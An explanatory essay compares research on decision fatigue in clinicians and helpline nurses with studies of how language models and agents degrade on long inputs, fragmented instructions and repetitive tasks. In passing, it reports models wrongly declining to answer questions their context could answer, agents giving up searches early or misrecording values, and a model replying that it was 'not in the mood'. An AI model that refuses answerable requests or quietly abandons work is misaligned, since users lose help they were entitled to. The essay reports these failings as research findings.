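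Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, used the patient's place in the doctor's day instead. They analysed 262,456 consultations recorded by 2,909 Australian general practitioners between 2013 and 2016. They expected tired doctors to prescribe more antibiotics and fewer statins, because the easy choice depends on the drug. A patient with a cough may expect antibiotics, and explaining why they won't help takes effort. To prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol to prevent heart disease, a doctor may have to remember to raise the subject, look up old test results and persuade a patient who feels well.

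Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 10% of their first patients of the day and 16.6% of their fortieth. The rate fell for two kinds of drug that prevent future harm, from 4.7% to 1.9% for statins and from 1.7% to 0.4% for osteoporosis drugs. Few doctors saw 40 patients in a day, so Maier and colleagues also estimated the change over 15 patients, about the daily average. After they adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of prescribing (the chance that a doctor prescribes a drug divided by the chance that they don't) rose by 8.7% for antibiotics and fell by 21.9% for statins and 25% for osteoporosis drugs. The same three patterns appeared in records from 2000 to 2003.

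Maier and colleagues' other two predictions were that doctors would prescribe more opioids and more benzodiazepines, which are mainly used to treat anxiety and insomnia. Neither prediction held. Opioid prescribing did not change. Benzodiazepine prescribing fell slightly in the newer records, mostly after the fortieth patient, and did not change in the older ones. Maier and colleagues suggest that strict Australian rules may have stopped opioids from being the easy choice. That may be right, but they offered this explanation only after seeing the result.

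The successful predictions have another possible explanation. The records did not show whether a patient had booked weeks ahead, booked that day or walked in. People who wake up with a fever need a same-day appointment and may have to take one in the afternoon, while someone who needs a cholesterol check can book a morning slot well in advance. That difference alone would raise antibiotic prescribing and lower statin prescribing as the day went on.

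A modest change in the mix of patients could produce a rise like the one in the Australian data, even if doctors' judgment stayed the same. For example, a doctor might give antibiotics to exactly half of patients with infections and to nobody else, all day long. If infections account for 20% of visits early in the day and 33% late in the day, that doctor's antibiotic rate rises from 10% to 16.5%, which almost exactly matches the Australian rise.

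The timing of the increase also raises doubts about whether fatigue caused it. The antibiotic prescribing rate rose most between the first five patients and the next five, then more slowly. Fatigue that builds up over a day would probably have its largest effects late in the day. Maier and colleagues suggest that doctors may quickly lose the motivation to talk patients out of antibiotics, but a change in the kind of patient after the first few appointments would explain the pattern equally well.

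One way to reduce this problem is to compare patients with the same complaint. In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) analysed about two million visits to 317 doctors in the Israeli army, using the hour of the visit as their measure of fatigue. They looked at antibiotics only among patients diagnosed with a respiratory infection, and at spinal X-rays only among patients with back pain. Neither showed a consistent trend over the day. The antibiotic rate was 9.7% at eight in the morning and 8.8% at four in the afternoon.

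Gutman and colleagues found changes in the decisions they measured across all patients, but not in those they measured among patients with the same diagnosis. Doctors granted sick leave at 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, with a dip after lunch. Gutman and colleagues attribute these changes to decision fatigue, but soldiers who are too ill to work probably come in first thing in the morning. We would expect the difference between the two groups of decisions if the mix of patients, rather than the doctors' judgment, changed during the day. This evidence is not conclusive, because the single-diagnosis samples were much smaller, at under 100,000 visits each, and a tired doctor might also diagnose patients differently.

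Gutman and colleagues' interpretation of the sick leave data also shows how easily the theory can be made to fit a result. The research on antibiotics treats giving patients what they want as the easy choice, whereas Gutman and colleagues treat refusing them as easy because it suits the army. If sick leave had risen during the day, the theory could have explained that too, as tired doctors giving in to their patients.

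CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, describes a study in which doctors discussed cancer screening less often later in the day. The researchers acknowledged that patients with late appointments might decline the discussion because they want to go home. During a colonoscopy, patients don't influence what the doctor notices in this way. Some earlier work suggested that doctors find more polyps in the morning, but CMAJ also reports a 2016 study in which doctors were no more likely to miss growths as the day went on, even when running late.

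Julia Allan and colleagues' study of nurses is harder to explain by the time of day. Nurses on a national medical helpline could advise callers to see another health professional the same day, which the researchers treated as the cautious and easier choice. Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2023) reports that the odds of this choice rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break. At that rate, the odds would be about 70% higher after ten calls. The total number of calls since the start of the shift made no significant difference, so if tiredness was the cause, an ordinary break was apparently enough to relieve it.

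### Nurses who answer the same callers

Andersson and colleagues tested the idea in a very similar job, at the Swedish advice line 1177 direct. One of them, Emil Persson, had earlier published evidence for decision fatigue. In that study, surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift but only about 20% of the last. Andersson's team assumed that published effects were too large and designed the new study to detect an effect half that size.

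The researchers first explored 203,100 judgments by 200 nurses to find comparisons in which the callers would be alike. They then fixed their predictions, their rules for leaving out calls and their statistical models. The journal accepted this plan in May 2024, before they had access to the records they would test it on.

Allan and Mona Maier, who have both published evidence for decision fatigue, reviewed the plan, according to Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*. They pointed out that two of the original predictions conflicted, because a nurse could hardly drift towards her usual rating and towards extreme ratings at once. They also worried that an afternoon nurse might already be hours into her shift by five o'clock, and that gaps of up to an hour between calls might be spent on paperwork instead of rest. Andersson and colleagues revised the predictions, defended the comparison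 of shifts and, as the reviewers had suggested, cut the longest gap that counted as a break to 40 minutes. The result is harder to dismiss because Allan and Maier raised their objections before it was known and found most of the answers satisfactory, whereas critics of the first large ego depletion replication attacked its task after the results were out.

The final plan contained two predictions. Tired nurses would fall back on their usual ratings. They would also rate callers as more urgent on average, because ruling out a serious condition takes more questions than telling the caller to see a doctor soon.

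Andersson and colleagues tested both predictions in two ways. In one, they compared nurses on overlapping shifts, when morning nurses 6.5 hours into their work and afternoon nurses who had just started answered the same pool of callers. Most of the nurses worked both kinds of shift, so the tired and rested groups were largely the same people. The statistical models also adjusted for each nurse's general tendency to rate high or low and for the half-hour in which the call came in.

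The other comparison used breaks of 8 to 40 minutes. Andersson and colleagues selected busy periods in which a nurse took at least five calls before a break and five after it, with no more than five minutes between calls. They compared ratings just before the break with those just after it. Because these calls came close together, time of day should have made little difference. This test is the closest to Allan's finding.

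None of the four results supported decision fatigue:

| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Estimated effect of fatigue, with 95% interval | Bayes factor in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning v. afternoon shift | Choosing the usual rating | 6,158 | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Morning v. afternoon shift | Urgency | 9,648 | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.102) | 22 |
| Before v. after a break | Choosing the usual rating | 2,779 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
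| Before v. after a break | Urgency | 3,794 | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that tired nurses chose their usual rating more often. In the comparison around breaks, both estimates are in the opposite direction from what decision fatigue would produce. Before a break, nurses were slightly less likely to choose their usual rating than after it, and they rated callers as slightly less urgent.

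The study covered 231,076 phone calls, but each test used only about 2,800 to 9,600 of them because most calls offer no fair comparison. At ten in the morning, for example, no afternoon nurse is working. The tests of nurses' usual ratings used fewer calls than the others, because a nurse needed at least eight other calls about the same type of complaint before the researchers could say what her usual rating was. All the samples were still large enough to detect the effect the researchers were looking for.

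### How strong is "22 to 1"?

For all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as they were under the alternative. The alternative is a range of possible effects, and this ratio, called a Bayes factor, depends on how likely the researcher assumed each size to be before seeing the data. If the range includes many huge effects, a small observed difference will count in favour of no effect, because the alternative mostly predicted a much bigger one.

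Andersson and colleagues used a very wide range. The urgency scale runs from 0 to 4, so no difference between groups can exceed 4 points, but their models allowed for effects with a standard deviation of 10. An approximate formula shows how much this matters:

BF₁₀ ≈ SE / √(SE² + τ²) × exp[z²τ² / 2(SE² + τ²)]

BF₁₀ is the Bayes factor in favour of an effect, SE is the standard error of the estimate, z is the estimate divided by its standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of the effects that the alternative hypothesis allows. On the overlapping shifts, morning nurses rated callers 0.071 points higher (SE 0.038). With τ = 10, the formula gives a Bayes factor of about 0.02, close to the published 0.023. Counting only effects in the predicted direction roughly doubles this to 0.045, or 22 to 1 against an effect.

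If effects under the alternative hypothesis are instead given a more realistic size, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points (d = 0.20, the effect the study aimed to detect), the formula gives 0.74, or about 1.4 after the same adjustment for direction. The urgency ratings in the shift comparison then slightly favour decision fatigue, but too weakly to count as evidence either way. The same calculation gives about 2.4 to 1 against a drift towards usual ratings on the overlapping shifts. The tests around breaks give stronger evidence, at roughly 11 to 1 and 15 to 1 against.

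The intervals are therefore a better guide than the Bayes factors. For urgency on the overlapping shifts, the best estimate is d = 0.05, equivalent to tired nurses rating one caller in 14 one level higher. The top of the interval, d = 0.10, would mean about one caller in seven. The interval fairly convincingly rules out an effect of 0.20, and so anything like the collapse in the parole data, but it does not rule out the effects of 0.04 to 0.10 found in the large laboratory replications.

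### What the clock alone would have shown

Andersson and colleagues also plotted urgency by time of day, as earlier researchers had done. Nurses gave the highest rating, meaning that the caller needed to see someone immediately, to 14.8% of callers at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. The increase from morning to midnight corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5, the effect size the study was designed to detect. A paper reporting only this pattern, based on over 100,000 calls, would have looked impressive.

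That conclusion would probably have been wrong, because the mix of callers changes over the day. Someone with a mild rash may call in the morning but is unlikely to call at midnight, while someone with chest pain will call at any hour. Clinics also close in the evening, so people who might have seen their own doctor call instead. Both changes raise the share of urgent calls. When tired and fresh nurses answered calls in the same half-hour, most of the apparent effect of tiredness disappeared.

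Urgency seemed to rise with each call during afternoon and night shifts but not during morning shifts. Fatigue should affect morning nurses too, whereas a change in callers during the evening would affect only the later shifts. Counting calls instead of hours would therefore not have separated fatigue from a change in callers.

Call length gave no clearer sign of fatigue. When both shifts were working, morning nurses, who had started earlier, had slightly shorter calls than afternoon nurses. But calls before a break, when nurses should also have been more tired, were slightly longer than calls after one. Nurses were about equally likely to consult someone else whether they were tired or fresh.

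Andersson and colleagues list several limits. The nurses worked for one organisation and used software that guided them through the symptoms, which may have kept their ratings steady. The team did not ask the nurses how tired they felt. The records did not mark breaks or the start and end of shifts, so the team inferred them from gaps between calls, and some of the inferred breaks may have been time spent on paperwork. The sample was smaller than planned, probably because the earlier records came partly from an unusually busy period of the COVID-19 pandemic. As a result, one of the four tests, on usual ratings around breaks, had slightly less statistical power than the plan required.

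The morning nurses had also had breaks during their 6.5 hours at work. A normal shift included half an hour for lunch and one or two 15-minute breaks. The shift comparison therefore tests whether fatigue builds up despite breaks. We can learn little from it about a doctor who works through a whole clinic without stopping. According to a British survey that Maier and colleagues cite in their Australian study, 77% of general practitioners take no break during a four-hour session.

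Finally, neither test measures accuracy, because the records contain ratings but no correct answers. If tired nurses overrated some callers and underrated others, the average urgency would stay the same. The test of usual ratings might detect some of this, because random mistakes would move nurses away from their habits.

### Reading mammograms in reverse

Breast screening offers a better measure of accuracy, because further tests can show whether a woman has cancer. It also closely resembles the laboratory work on vigilance, because few of the women have cancer and the specialists who read their mammograms (breast X-rays) look at one normal case after another. In England, two readers normally check each woman's images, working in batches.

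If attention falls during a batch, two readers who follow the same order will both be at their worst on the women at the end. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested a simple remedy in a randomised trial of about 1.2 million women and 360 readers at 46 English screening centres. The second reader went through half of the batches in the same order as the first reader and the other half in reverse, so that the women one reader saw last were the first the other saw.

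Reversing the order made almost no difference. The readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order, and they called back about the same share of women for more tests. If attention had dropped sharply by the end of each batch, the two groups' results should have differed, because both readers in the same-order group would have been tired when they reached the last cases.

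The trial does not rule out that readers got worse during a batch, because the second reading may have caught too few extra cancers for the decline to show. In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's data to track how each reader's performance changed during a batch. Readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms as they went on, while the share of cancers they detected did not change significantly. Their overall accuracy therefore improved, rather than showing the usual vigilance decrement.

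Warming up may explain this. A reader who has just seen 20 normal mammograms has a fresh sense of what normal looks like, and may stop worrying about harmless features. Unlike the volunteers in laboratory vigilance tasks, the screening readers were experts, worked through batches averaging about 30 women and could largely set their own pace. Their results are a reason not to assume that laboratory declines carry over to skilled work, though they do not show what would happen after several hours without a break.

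### Versions of decision fatigue that could still be true

The strong version of decision fatigue, in which judgment declines steeply within hours in almost any demanding job, is inconsistent with these studies. Its most dramatic evidence, from the parole boards, can be explained in at least two ways that don't involve tired judges. Andersson and colleagues found at most a small difference between tired and fresh nurses who were given the same callers.

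The evidence here doesn't rule out a weak general effect of around d = 0.05, which could change many decisions across a national health service. But knowing about such an effect would be little help in deciding whether to trust a particular nurse at three in the afternoon, because nurses differ from one another far more than that. Among nurses who took more than 200 calls, the middle half gave the highest urgency rating to between 11.5% and 19.5% of callers.

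Fatigue may also build up during long stretches without rest. Allan and colleagues' finding supports this, while Andersson and colleagues' tests around breaks count against it. But the two teams measured different outcomes, and the Swedish nurses had often taken only a few calls in a row. Some people may also be more susceptible to fatigue than others. In the Australian records, the change in antibiotic prescribing over the day varied from doctor to doctor, so an average close to zero could hide a real decline in a few of them.

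Tiredness most plausibly affects decisions that people can avoid making. A helpline nurse has to give every caller a rating, however tired she is, but a doctor seeing a patient about a sore knee can choose not to bring up cholesterol. That may be why the Australian study found its largest changes in prescriptions for statins and osteoporosis drugs, although the way appointments are booked could also explain the pattern. A clinic could test this by having its software randomly assign appointment times to patients due a cholesterol check, then counting how many at each time leave with a prescription.

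## Tests that give a model the same problem in a longer input

The Swedish researchers could compare tired and rested nurses only at the times of day when both were answering the same callers. Models are easier to test because a researcher can ask the same question twice, once on its own and once with thousands of words of irrelevant text added. If the second answer is worse, the cause can't be a harder question. Researchers call this decline context-length degradation, or context rot.

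In one example from *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) told a model that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46, then asked for x3. The model answered 146. When they inserted 25,000 blank spaces before repeating the question, the model's response gave x2 as 100 but concluded that x3 couldn't be found without the value of x2.

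### Why extra text could make an answer worse

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it uses attention to combine information from the earlier ones. It first gives each earlier token a score for how relevant it is at that moment. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, aᵢ is its weight, and the sum covers every token the model can attend to. The model then multiplies the information from each token by its weight and adds up the results. Because the weights sum to one, adding tokens reduces the weight on the others.

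In attention dilution, a relevant token gets a smaller share of the attention weight as irrelevant tokens are added. For example, if the token holding the answer scores 5 and every irrelevant token scores 0, their exponentials are about 148 and 1. With 100 irrelevant tokens, the answer token gets 148/248 of the weight, or 60%. With 1,000 it gets 13%, and with 10,000 it gets 1.5%.

A model can avoid dilution by scoring the important token higher. To keep half the weight among n irrelevant tokens, that token must score ln(n) higher than the others, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 9.2 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in filler raises the required gap by only 2.3. Models also compute many sets of attention weights, and one set may favor the important token even if the others don't.

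The position of the important text may also matter. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models often overlooked information in the middle of a long input, a pattern they called "lost in the middle". This became a common explanation for failures on long inputs, but in newer tests it appears in some tasks and not in others. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports it in three recent models given inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. But in one of the tests for Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), moving a sentence among 11 positions made no notable difference.

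Training could also be responsible, because a model that learned mostly from short texts has had little training in connecting tokens that are far apart. But training on longer texts can also reduce performance. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), models trained with context windows of intermediate length generally did best. Performance levelled off or began to fall once the training window was 15 to 32 times as long as the average test text.

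### Removing possible causes one at a time

Du and colleagues tested some of these explanations on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each problem began with the necessary information, followed by unrelated essays and then the question. To check that the models could still find the information, the researchers asked them to copy it exactly. When multiple-choice problems were stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 perfectly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

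The models copied the information and solved the problem in separate runs, so a model that finds the information when told to copy it might still overlook it while solving the problem. But the result shows that a model can score well at finding text and still answer poorly.

The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces. The losses were generally smaller, but with 30,000 spaces Llama still scored 48 points lower at adding three numbers from a list of 50. When they moved the information to the end, right beside the question, scores still fell by up to 20 points. They also masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, scores fell by 8 to 50 points.

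Masking rules out dilution because the softmax covers the same tokens as in the short version, so only the distance between the information and the question has changed. Putting the information beside the question keeps that distance short but leaves thousands of spaces to take up attention. Scores fell in both cases, so neither dilution nor distance can be the whole explanation.

Du and colleagues conclude that length itself does harm, but their tests don't quite support this. Both models encode only the distances between tokens, so masking filler placed before the information would have left them with almost exactly the short problem. The harm may come from dilution in one test and from distance between tokens in the other. Masking may also cause some harm. Llama lost 50 points on coding problems with masked filler but only 19 with blank spaces, although masked filler should be less distracting.

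Like some earlier researchers, Du and colleagues suspect that training causes the problem with distance, but they did not test this by training a model differently.

Larger commercial models did better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes adding numbers from the list, even with 30,000 blank spaces. On school maths problems with the same filler, GPT-4o's score fell 7 points, while Gemini's rose about 6.

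Mistral regained most of its lost accuracy when Du and colleagues had it copy out the relevant information, then gave it that copy and the question in a new, short prompt. On maths problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised its score from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without the essays.

### What the surrounding text contains

Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models do better when they receive only the relevant text. But its researchers published their code, and they tested 18 models from several companies. In the main test, they hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that the sentence answered. They then made the text longer while keeping the sentence and question the same.

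All the models got worse as the text grew, and they got worse faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. Performance also fell when the text contained a misleading sentence, such as advice from a college professor when the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate. Four such sentences lowered performance more than one did, and the harm was greater in longer texts.

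All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order. Dilution in its simplest form gives no reason to expect this, because it depends only on how many irrelevant tokens there are and how they score. One might even expect the opposite, since a hidden sentence ought to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma doesn't explain the result.

In a more realistic test, Chroma asked 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Models received either the full history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, averaging about 300. Every model did much better with the short version. The gap was largest for Claude models, partly because they often declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, answered that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. Letting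 models think before answering improved their results on both versions, but a gap remained.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of length alone, because the model had to find the relevant parts of the full history, while someone had already picked them out for the short version.

### Agents with more to read

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) adapts 15 tasks from *The Tool Decathlon* to test how well agents perform as their context grows. In one task, an agent has to find all of a student's final exams in course announcements and emails, then list them in a spreadsheet. To make the task longer, the researchers added courses and messages but left the instructions unchanged. They measured length as the number of tokens in everything the agent would need to read, and created 75 versions of the tasks at each length.

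| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

These declines are much steeper than those Du and colleagues found in large models, but an agent with 16 times as much to read also has more exams it could miss. If Claude made errors at a constant rate per token, its 96% success rate at 8,000 tokens would fall to about 52% at 128,000, even if it read every message equally well. Its actual score was 34%, so the extra chances to fail could account for much of the fall but not all of it. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation predicts a success rate below 1%, but the actual rate was 38.7%. Most of its failures on the short tasks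 must therefore have had causes that don't grow with the amount of text.

The longest tasks also exceeded the context windows of Claude and DeepSeek. When this happened, the software dropped the oldest text, so these models sometimes had to look up the same information again.

Zeng and colleagues also found failures that were rare on short tasks. One agent had to search a shop's more than 200 products for those that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. Another agent read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. Beyond 96,000 tokens of reading material, most agents stopped increasing their number of tool calls, even though information remained unread.

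Stopping early looks like the decline in effort expected from fatigue, but agents did better when they could write a short program that called the tools and returned only the final result. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%. Such programs keep most of the text out of the context, though they may also have helped by going through every page of results.

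Agents also fail at longer tasks for reasons other than context length. *ProgramDistill* (2026) found that scores on software repair tasks fell as the tasks required more interdependent repairs, even among runs with contexts of similar length. Mittal found that padding the context lowered agents' success, but that success fell no faster with additional steps than it did without padding.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

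In conversation, people often explain what they want a little at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting 600 complete instructions into short pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, the user first asks how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, later adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and finally adds that two melt every 15 minutes.

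Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. Rewording the instructions explains little of the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received the same pieces together in one message. In a smaller test, even two turns were enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini less reliable.

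Models seem to fail mainly because they answer too soon. A model told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60 may answer three hours. When it is then told about the melting, the answer should change to five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. But the first answer and any assumptions behind it remain in the context, and the model may adjust that answer when it should start again.

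In coding and maths, conversations scored an average of 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Some of this difference may come from the design. A correct answer ended the conversation, so if Laban and Hayashi measured progress by the number of turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt would always be in the last turn and count as late.

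Better evidence comes from conversations in which the user repeated every piece of the instruction in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces in a single message in a new conversation. It had everything it needed in one message both times, so the earlier conversation probably lowered its score. This resembles self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

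Early guesses would also explain why results varied so much more from one run to the next. When Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times, the models' scores in their better runs were only 16% lower than with complete instructions, so the models could often still solve the problem. But the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

### How much the newest models still lose

At least one leading model is much better at finding information in very long inputs than an earlier model was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, gives results for a test in which the model must retrieve the response to one of eight similar requests in a long conversation. With inputs of between about 500,000 and a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

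Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports a steeper decline on the company's own version of the test. Agentpedia reports scores for Anthropic's models on a task in which the model must search a network of connected points. The scores come from a June 2026 system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks.

| Test | Model | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar requests (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256,000–512,000 tokens | 73.8% at 512,000–1 million |
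| Similar requests (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 100% at 256,000–512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000–1 million |
| Similar requests (Google) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8% at 128,000 | 54.0% at 1 million |
| Network search | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 at 256,000 | 68.1 at 1 million |
| Network search | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 at 256,000 | 79.4 at 1 million |

The companies used different tests, so we can't compare them from this table. The network search also gets harder as the input grows, because a longer input describes a larger network. Even so, wherever the table includes a model and its predecessor, the newer model lost less.

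Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's ongoing challenges. That looks nearly right for finding text, but the small models Du and colleagues tested gave worse answers when the input was longer, even when they could find the text they needed.

Two studies from October 2026 suggest that this difference between finding information and using it persists. In *LEAPS* (2026), models recalled information about as well when inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but they got steadily worse at tracking a long chain of changes. They got better at learning patterns from examples at first, probably because longer inputs contained more examples, and then got worse. In *General Decision Models*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy even between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Repeating Du and colleagues' experiments on GPT-6 Astra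 would show whether the strongest models still have this problem.

### Why a worse first answer is not fatigue

The decline in these tests can appear in a model's first answer. If fatigue were the cause, the first answer should be the best. A nurse who had just started her shift would not be tired, however long the caller's medical history was.

Fatigue from reading the longer input does not seem to explain Mistral's loss of accuracy. A person who had to read a history of 113,000 tokens, which is as long as a book, might be tired by the end and would still be tired if then given a one-page summary. Mistral regained most of its lost accuracy as soon as it received the short version. It also did worse when the filler was masked, which left it nothing extra to read.

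Some outputs do sound tired. In another test, Chroma asked models to copy a long series of repeated words. Given 5,000 words, mostly "golden", the small model Qwen3-8B wrote "I'm not in the mood" and suggested going to the beach. The model could have produced these words without anything like tiredness, because models learn from human writing, where complaints often follow tedious repetition. The copying results are also harder to interpret than those of Chroma's other tests, because the model's own output becomes a large part of its context.

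Agents that give up during a long search look more like tired workers. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on questions that required many web searches. As the context grew, the agents increasingly gave up or offered answers they admitted were uncertain. This could be because harder questions led to longer searches, so the researchers removed parts of the agents' history to see whether their behavior changed.

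Removing everything except the latest three rounds almost eliminated both giving up and uncertain wrong answers, but many more runs never reached an answer. Removing only the older search results made agents work for longer, because they had to look for some of the information again. On one set of questions, GLM-4.7's average rose from 27.5 rounds to 48.5, while its context shrank from about 67,000 tokens to 18,000. Overall, agents gave up or gave uncertain wrong answers less often despite the extra rounds, whereas they would be expected to give up more often if the work itself were wearing them out.

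## Tests that repeat the same step many times

Researchers have tested whether models get worse as they work by having them repeat one easy step tens or hundreds of times, much as psychologists tire people with a long, uniform task. Because every step is about equally hard, researchers can calculate how well a model would do if its accuracy on each step didn't decline.

### What a constant error rate predicts

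Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting t steps right in a row is p multiplied by itself t times, or p^t. The length at which it succeeds half the time is the t that makes p^t equal to 0.5:

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model has the same probability p of getting each step right, regardless of earlier steps, its chance of making no mistakes falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. If p is 0.99, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. If p is 0.999, it is about 693. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost equal to −(1 − p), so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can go about ten times as many steps before its chance falls to 50%.

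A fatigue-like effect would be a fall in per-step accuracy as the task goes on. For example, a model that gets 99% of its first 50 steps right and 98% of the next 50 would finish about 22% of 100-step tasks without an error, compared with 37% if it had stayed at 99%. But a model with a steady accuracy of 98.5% would also finish about 22%, so researchers have to score the individual steps to tell the two apart.

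*The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of agents on long tasks, treats the constant-error calculation as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. Agents sometimes notice and fix mistakes, which raises their success above p^t. Mistakes may also cluster in certain runs. If a model gets 99% of steps right on average but makes all its mistakes in a tenth of its runs, it will finish 90% of hundred-step tasks.

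Some results fall below the prediction instead. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. At the same error rate, it should have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes the shortfall to one mistake leading to others. But if the first mistake already ruins the task, later ones can't lower the success rate further. The shortfall must therefore have come from recoverable mistakes, a drop in accuracy before any mistake, or harder steps in the long tasks.

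### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that leaves out most of these complications and requires no plan or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

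Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model had updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. One early mistake therefore did not cause every later turn to be marked wrong.

The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, so the failures were not just the result of a constant error rate adding up. When the researchers tested the parts of the task separately, the models could look up numbers or add pairs of them almost perfectly for a long time. They slowly got worse at keeping a running total, even when they were given the numbers directly, which suggests that carrying the total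 forward caused much of the decline.

As such a run goes on, the context gets longer, which can hurt performance by itself, and it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, controlling what share of them were wrong, and then checked whether the model got turn 100 right.

With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, as one would expect if accuracy degrades with context length. Very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. But when Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell in the very large models too, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning.

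Fatigue would not produce this result, because all the histories had the same number of turns and the model had written none of the replies in them. If the amount of work were responsible, accuracy at turn 100 should have been the same whether the earlier totals were right or wrong.

A likelier cause is that language models learn largely by predicting how a text continues. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a plausible continuation. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct examples, because the model follows their pattern. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, which may be why increasing model size solved the problem of length in this test but not the problem of earlier errors leading to more errors.

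Sinha and colleagues contrast their models with people, who usually improve at a task with practice. They did not test any people, but the English mammogram readers fit this pattern, becoming faster and raising fewer false alarms during a batch. But half an hour or more of demanding work can make people worse at a second task. Still, a model's weights stay the same as it works, so unlike a person, it can benefit from practice only through the text in its context, where its own wrong answers serve as bad examples.

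### Models that reason before they answer

The effect did not appear when Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, meaning the models wrote out intermediate thinking before they answered. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier total was wrong.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Developers train these models partly by rewarding correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn more independently. In the reasoning the researchers read, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

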